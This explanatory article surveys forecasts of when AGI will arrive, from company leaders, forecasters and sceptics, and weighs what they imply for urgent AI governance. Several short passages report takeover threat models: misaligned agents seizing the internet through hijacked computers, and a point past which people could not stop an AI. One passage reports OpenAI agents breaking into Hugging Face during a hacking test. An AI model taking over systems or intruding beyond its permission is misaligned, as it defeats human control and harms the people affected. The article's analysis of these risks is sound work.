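# Arguments that AGI is close, and what they imply for how urgently AI should be governed

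## What it means to say AGI is close

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. The heads of several companies that build the most capable AI models expect it within a few years, and some think it has arrived. Other people expect it to take decades, or expect AI to change working life slowly however capable the models become. The date matters to governments because laws, safety research and treaties take years to prepare. But people who argue about the date often mean different kinds of AI or different events, so forecasts that seem to conflict may be compatible.

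Predictions of machine intelligence go back to the beginnings of computing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, traces the discussion to writers such as Alan Turing in 1950 and Herbert Simon in 1965. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040, and in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each settled on the late 2020s. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using the term "AGI" in 1997 and Legg with coining it independently in 2001. Talk of thinking machines was disreputable in those years. People "thought you were a nutcase", the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra reached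 a median forecast of 2050 by reasoning from the computation needed to train a human brain. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", the Hindustan Times reported in *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Definitions in use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, split this definition into breadth and autonomy, and judged that Astra had moved further on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores don't settle whether Astra meets the definition, because the definition doesn't specify which work counts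 or whether "humans" means average workers or good ones.

OpenAI also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Brockman thought Astra qualified. Days earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". The wording once had legal force because AGI was a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It no longer is, and Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took to mean a marketing term.

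In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This is easier to meet than OpenAI's definition because it leaves out jobs like plumbing and nursing, but its 90% threshold is stricter than OpenAI's "most". An AI meets the definition if it is able to do the jobs, whether or not employers use it for them.

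*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, without considering jobs. It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and gives each ability equal weight. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the score as a predictor of automation, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

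The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates a series of milestones, which it has set out in its 2025 model, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in later posts:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
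- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its charts the project calls this AGI.
- Artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Coding and research come early in the series because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Forecasters treat this as a special case because growth could be faster than exponential. If some measure of capability, A, grows by a constant percentage each year, the curve is exponential. If AI does the research, the percentage may itself rise as A rises. In the simplest version, that percentage is proportional to A, so dA/dt = kA². The solution, A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(kA₀), which is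 why the word "singularity" is used. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and expect frictions to bend the curve into an S long before that point. Nobody knows where those frictions would begin for AI research.

Definitions of AGI differ so much that the same system can pass one and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing, the efficiency of learning new skills or levels of capability did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence of AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the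 result is more an illustration than a measurement. Real cases are easy to find, though. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said earlier in 2026 that AGI already existed, meaning an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

One person can therefore hold several dates without contradiction. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave even odds to an Automated Coder by mid-2032, and a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years. Asked when "AGI" was coming, Lifland could honestly have named the early 2030s or something later. The dates were much further apart in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than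 human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap is probably due more to how the questions were framed than to anything about AI.

### Timelines as probability distributions

In this debate, a timeline is the set of probabilities a person assigns to the dates when a stated milestone might arrive. Alexander puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. People repeat the median, which here is 2034.

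The year 2034 is the median of Alexander's forecast, not a prediction that AGI will arrive that year. If each year means the end of that year, he puts a quarter of the probability in the eighteen months after he wrote, a quarter in 2028 to 2034, a quarter in 2035 to 2045, and the rest after 2045 or never. An average month in the first period therefore has more than four times the probability of an average month in the second.

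Alexander has several reasons for giving so wide a range. AI already answers questions harder than most office work requires, and its remaining faults (confusion, poor initiative, invented facts) seem to be shrinking on a trend that would reach human level near the early end of the range. Recursive self-improvement could bring the date forward, though he thinks nobody knows by how much. A shortage of computing power around 2028, or an inability to learn on the job, could push it back. The final quarter partly allows for the possibility that he is wrong about everything.

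In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published their separate forecasts for an Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These forecasts show how much a median leaves out.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
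| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts are about two years apart at the median and forty years apart at the 90% mark, but five months apart at the 10% mark. A minister who only wanted to know whether to have something ready by mid-2027 would get much the same answer from all three forecasters. A median can also move while the 10% date does not. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median came forward by two and a half years, while the 10% date stayed at about mid-2027.

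Some of the spread comes from modelling choices that evidence has barely constrained. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR pointed to one parameter in the AI Futures Project's then-current model, which governs whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete comes faster than the last. Changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Genewein and colleagues conclude more generally that when growth compounds, errors compound too, and the median "may not be very informative for decision-making".

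Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This includes its November forecast, which puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A short timeline based on this assumption leaves open whether governments will act and whether acting would make a difference.

### Which event the date refers to

A capability exists in a laboratory before the public can use it. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), within days of Astra's launch OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and attributed it to an internal model more capable than Astra. Release can also come in stages. OpenAI has restricted Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of vetted users, Business Standard reported. For a regulator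 worried that a model will be stolen or that its makers will lose control of it, the relevant date is when the capability first exists in the laboratory, while the release date matters more for misuse by customers.

Economic change comes later still, as AI spreads into everyday use across firms and institutions, a process called diffusion. Alexander treats diffusion as a gap that starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives separate odds for it and for two other gaps that start at the same point.

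| Time from AGI, on Alexander's definition, until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

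The ten-year median for diffusion is based on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most of them. Alexander halves that because AI has so far spread faster than the PC did. If diffusion takes longer, regulation will probably be the reason. The main argument that it will be faster is that a sufficiently capable AI could install itself, whereas a firm adopting computers had to hire an IT department.

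In these figures, the median gap to superhuman AI is shorter than the median gap to wide use, so in most of the futures Alexander imagines, AI better than any human expert exists before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading. Someone watching employment statistics for a sign that AGI was near would therefore see it late.

The last row is the point of no return. Alexander calls the number hand-wavy because it is the product of other guesses. The phrase also has no settled meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, uses it for the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and distinguishes it from visible AI takeover and from human extinction. Others blur these distinctions, and Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people say "humanity no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

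### From nearness to urgency

The argument that a near AGI makes governance urgent needs more than a date. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. It carries a serious risk of harm.
3. Safeguards take time to devise, agree and put into effect.
4. Late action cannot repair the harm.
5. Acting now would help.

In its charter, OpenAI worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger it proposed was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

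*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument more strongly. It says that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or to pace it by deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve. It gives three reasons: companies are not on track to align such a system, using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position, and China could probably steal the training recipe. These are claims about risk or readiness that don't follow from the forecast, so a reader could accept the date and dispute all three.

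Critics of the case for urgent governance dispute different premises. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the claim that AGI may arrive soon, calling large language models "deeply flawed imitators", in remarks that R&D World reported. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues summarise as meaning that its effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and will come at a pace societies can adapt to. If that is right, societies have time to correct mistakes as they appear, and the premise that late action cannot repair the harm looks weak even if very capable models arrive next year. Others accept the danger but doubt that acting now would help, because early rules might target the wrong thing or bind only the countries willing to adopt them.

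The premise about nearness requires only that AGI *may* arrive soon. Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 could be enough to support it if the possible harm is grave, even with a median of 2034. So people can accept or reject the whole argument whether they expect AGI next year or have a fairly distant median.

Arguments for urgency also have to use "AGI" in the same sense throughout. Huang's app-making agent may well exist, but its existence implies very little about catastrophic risk. Whether late action can repair the harm depends on when the point of no return comes, which by Alexander's figures could be a year or several decades after AGI.

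Mowshowitz argues that a plan for acting now is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

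## The case that AGI is one to three years away

Many of the people who expect AGI within three years run the companies trying to build it. Some of their evidence is public, such as benchmark scores, and some comes from watching unreleased models work. They disagree more than the headlines suggest about what will arrive.

### What company leaders have forecast

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he forecasts "powerful AI" rather than AGI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His standard is much higher than Alexander's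 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

Amodei first gave this definition in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024), he thought the benefits might begin as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, so his earliest date had moved back by roughly a year. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, a moderator at Davos that month reminded him that he had once named 2026 or 2027, and he replied that he didn't expect that forecast to be far off. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole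 internet with a network of hijacked computers.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said he would rather define that target than look for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. As an intermediate step, OpenAI planned to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

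OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the intern goal, by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" seems about right, since over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI wants the 2028 researcher to work under human supervision too, so it could hit that target without having the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project forecasts. On 1 December 2026 Altman said that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*.

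Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has a strict definition of AGI and has changed his predicted date the most. In an interview covered in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, adding, "And I mean all." He also proposes testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes the test and notes that Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind in August to become Alphabet's chief scientist.

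The forecasts below come from the Davos transcript, from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* and from a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

| When Hassabis spoke | What he forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Possibly still five to ten years away | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
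| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's forecast is perhaps a year or two earlier than it was in January. Compared with December, the early end of his range is two years earlier and the late end is six years earlier. The December and January statements don't fit together well, because even odds by 2030 leave only half the probability for the whole period after that.

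Google's other leaders have talked more about AI improving itself. In October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that Google was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. He described a continuum on which agents and human researchers build models together, and expected more progress along it in 2027. Earlier that month, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Neither remark gives a date for AGI. Brin's idea of AGI may also be broader than Amodei's. In June, Brin said the missing piece was the physical world, not language, according to Liang (2026), *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*. A system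 that worked only through a computer could count as what Amodei calls powerful AI and still lack that piece.

Over 2026, Amodei's and Hassabis's dates moved closer together, mostly because Hassabis changed his, while OpenAI's target did not change. This is some evidence that the companies are seeing similar signs internally, but it is weaker than three independent forecasts would be, because all three men follow the same trends and one another's models.

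### Scaling laws

Amodei's argument begins with scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of text. Researchers then measure its error on text it hasn't seen: the lower the probability the model gave to what actually came next, the larger the error. Some error will always remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The reducible part, L, falls as developers spend more computing power, C, on training:

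L = aC^(−b)

Researchers estimate the constants a and b from past training runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the computing power then multiplies L by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving L takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computing power. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line that slopes gently down.

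A new training method that reaches the same error with half the computing power has the same effect as doubling C. Better algorithms can therefore sustain progress for a while without new chips, and when both improve, their gains multiply.

A smooth curve like this makes the next model's error fairly predictable, but it doesn't give a date for AGI. The formula relates error to computing power and not to time, so a forecaster has to assume how fast C will grow. If C grew fourfold a year, it would be 64 times larger after three years and L would be about 19% lower. Forecasters also can't tell from the formula whether that would be enough for AGI, because nobody has found a value of L at which a model becomes as capable as a skilled person.

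Average error is also a poor guide to what a model can do. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 5% of such tasks. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. In real tasks a model can notice and fix its mistakes, so accuracy at each step matters less. But the example shows why a model can improve steadily for years and remain useless for long tasks, and how a slight improvement in accuracy can look like a sudden new ability.

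Amodei's version of the scaling laws is broader than the formula. He says that with more computing power and more training tasks, AI gets predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". The evidence for this comes from benchmarks, so it can't cover skills that nobody has a good test for, which may include some of the ones that matter most in research.

OpenAI calls perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Researchers can use perplexity to rank models and see whether progress is speeding up, but to forecast AGI from it, they would also need to know what score AGI requires.

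### From trends to a date

The best-supported part of the case is that AI has improved quickly for a long time. In January 2026 Amodei pointed out that three years earlier AI had struggled with elementary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, while some of the strongest engineers he knew were now handing it almost all their coding. Outsiders can check much of this. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, cites an index, built by the research group Epoch AI from 37 benchmarks, that has risen faster since early 2024.

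AI has also repeatedly passed its supposed limits. Todd notes that the faster trend began at about the time people were saying that training on ever more text had reached its limit. Altman said in December that few people at the start of 2026 had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. This record is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that AI has reached its limit, but a weaker reason to think there is no limit, since people can be wrong many times about where a limit is and one may still exist further on.

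Of the abilities AI still lacks, completing long tasks is the easiest to measure, and the gap is closing. Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. For Opus 4.6, Todd gives 14 hours, although the figure drops to one hour if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. A reader of Todd's post objected to extrapolating this trend to projects lasting months, arguing that a junior developer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks does not automatically become able to plan and lead a huge project.

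Progress on memory and judgement is harder to measure. In April Hassabis named continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems, along with basic errors in reasoning. At Davos he had also named the ability to come up with the right question or theory, which he considers the highest level of scientific creativity. OpenAI's records suggest that this gap was still wide in August. Its researchers were delegating more of every kind of work to agents, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents produced. People who say these gaps are closing are mostly extrapolating from progress in other areas.

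Amodei and Hassabis disagree about whether that extrapolation is sound. Amodei thinks AI is improving fairly uniformly in every area, so it may not matter in the end that it is better at some tasks than others. Hassabis thinks coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because a computer can verify the output, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need a laboratory experiment to test it. If Hassabis is right, a trend measured mainly on code and mathematics will make AGI look closer than it is.

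Amodei concludes from the trend that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything, though he says the continuation isn't certain. Todd expected something like AGI in three to four years, or about 2029 to 2030, if trends merely continued from spring 2026, and in one to two years if progress accelerated. By his estimates, then, AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028 only if progress accelerates, and the most likely cause of that is AI doing AI research.

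For that step, outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to reveal. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work, and might be one to two years from building the next generation on its own. He also wrote that he could "feel the pace of progress" from inside the company, which may well be informative, but nobody else can check it. OpenAI has published more, reporting that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. The company warned, however, that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

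Insiders disagree about how far AI has come in improving itself. Most of the researchers whom the firm Gladstone AI interviewed, including some at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months, the Hindustan Times reported. But in its report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

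One of Amodei's shorter forecasts, made at Davos, was a guess that models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish within 6 to 12 months. That period is nearly over, and in September people at DeepMind still had to correct about 88% of code changes, according to the iXBT article. The figure is for DeepMind rather than Amodei's company, Anthropic, but it suggests that the last part of the job is taking longer to automate than the first.

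The case also relies on nobody having found a firm barrier to AGI. Hassabis believes that systems able to form new scientific theories are possible, but that "one or two missing ingredients" may stand in the way. The argument for a specific date is weakest here. Forecasters can use trends to estimate roughly when AGI will arrive if it needs only more of what already works, but a necessary discovery might come next year or in fifteen years, and a scaling curve won't help them predict when.

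Amodei sees a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few.

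## The case that AGI is further off or will change society slowly

Most people who doubt that AGI will remake society within three years hold one of two conflicting views. Some think AI will keep improving fast, but that people and organisations will need decades to reorganise around it. Others think today's methods lack something essential to AGI that has yet to be discovered. An impressive new model is evidence against the second view but hardly any against the first. If the second view is right, change could still come quickly once somebody makes the discovery.

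### Four stages between a model and its effects

The best-known statement of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" has caused confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word allows for enormous effects. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, rather than something like a separate species that determines its own future, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades.

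*AI as Normal Technology* reaches its estimate of decades by dividing progress into stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan's slides of the same title, from a World Bank conference, give examples and obstacles for each stage. The last two stages together make up diffusion.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
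| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which measure how much AI raises people's output | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark covers only the first row. Narayanan notes that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The last row is the least predictable because nobody can change an institution alone. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite serious and obvious drawbacks.

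Simple arithmetic explains why a better model might not help much. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four in the laboratory and six in clinical trials. An AI that did the laboratory work instantly would cut the total to six years, and no amount of extra intelligence in the laboratory would cut it further. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of a process by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

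1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Here p is 0.4, so the limit is about 1.67. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI repeatedly turns out to help with parts of a workflow that weren't the bottleneck, because earlier technology had already sped those parts up. People who expect faster change can accept the formula and dispute p. An AI that could also design better trials and fill in the regulator's forms would raise it.

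Slow adoption may hold back invention too. Narayanan thinks developers have finished learning from the internet and that AI now has to learn by doing, which can happen only as fast as people use it. Steve Newman illustrates this with two Google projects in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars had been in development for about 20 years, with painstaking field trials at each stage, and still weren't available on freeways or in snow when Newman wrote. How much slow adoption holds AI back depends on whether most intellectual work is more like chess or driving. Mathematics and much of coding have turned out to be closer to chess because, as Hassabis says, a computer can check the answer.

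The two camps disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor say people confuse deployment, which can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of users overnight, with diffusion, which depends on what those users do with it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026.

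Radiology has held up better as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But official projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doubts that any particular thing radiologists do better than AI explains this projected growth, and suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it contains.

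### The electrified factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. Devine (1983) reconstructs this history in *From Shafts to Wires* from engineers' accounts of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory.

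American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This could not have saved much, because driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and perhaps only a twentieth. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, typically saving 20 to 25% of the coal. Factories gained most when they gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes anywhere in the plant, because the ceiling was clear. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers.

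The best engineers understood the advantage by about 1901, but most factories took another two decades to gain it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. On the index Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour of labour rose 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and 72% in the next ten. The economic historian Paul David (1989) remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the later surge to the new kind of factory that electricity made possible.

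Steam took about sixty years from James Watt's patent to raise productivity much. According to an IMF article (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. Electricity took about forty years from its first use in a factory to the productivity surge, and the personal computer, by Alexander's estimate, took about twenty to spread through the jobs where it was invaluable. These intervals don't measure quite the same thing, and there are only three of them, but they hardly suggest that AI must take as long as electricity did.

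Unlike a motor, AI could help to redesign the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, in law and in how organisations coordinate, so the system can't remove them by improving itself. That seems right for a hospital or a court, but less convincing for a new firm built around AI from the start, or for an AI company, which can use its own models for its research as soon as they are ready.

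Critics dispute both the reasoning and the analogy. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, since its effects may be gradual only at first. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that people could turn to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they will turn to when machines replace brains. The writer reads Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI within a few decades, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for it.

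The weakest part of the theory, for governance, is the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The break-in did not depend on any customer or firm adopting the agents first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is already a form of deployment, and that better isolation is the sort of external control they recommend. But then "deployment" includes activity inside a laboratory, and the long delay they predict before AI is widely adopted gives no protection against the risks of that activity.

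### What they grant now

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published that November to launch STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. They think many AI chief executives ignore the obstacles because they expect superintelligence to remove them, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics ignore them too. People who defend existing professions and rules, in their view, see the obstacles clearly but treat them as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

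In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI research was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and hardly discussed it because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first item on their research agenda is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still doubt that it is near. In their view, AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, but the gap between its performance on those and on open-ended tasks is growing. In their first test, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

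They have also become more willing to call for large changes. In the 2025 essay, they said that keeping control of AI wouldn't require drastic policy interventions. In the new one, they say that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". These statements are compatible, since one is about control and the other about adaptation, but a reader of the first essay could easily have concluded that governments had less to do than the new one suggests.

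Narayanan and Kapoor put institutional reform first, and medicine shows why. If clinical trials limit how quickly AI can cure diseases, they ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for example by accepting some tests that researchers run on computers. Among defences, they prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Aligning one company's model does not stop someone from misusing another's. Narayanan had argued earlier that trying to keep models out of the wrong hands makes things worse, because the shock is more sudden when the attempt fails.

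Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that institutions are among the slowest things to change, so a defence that depends on reforming them could come well after the danger if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. They do grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

It is hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. They wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities. But when asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025, and people will be able to judge that prediction by the end of next year.

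### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the most prominent person who thinks the main AI companies are using the wrong method. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative. LeCun accepts that language models are very good at writing code and will get more useful. But he says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026.

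A language model gives a text the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and writes by choosing one piece at a time. LeCun objects that such a model learns how people describe the world without learning how the world behaves. It also has no lasting memory, since it can consult only a limited window of text and doesn't learn from new experience. In talks since about 2023 he has added that its small errors compound over a long answer.

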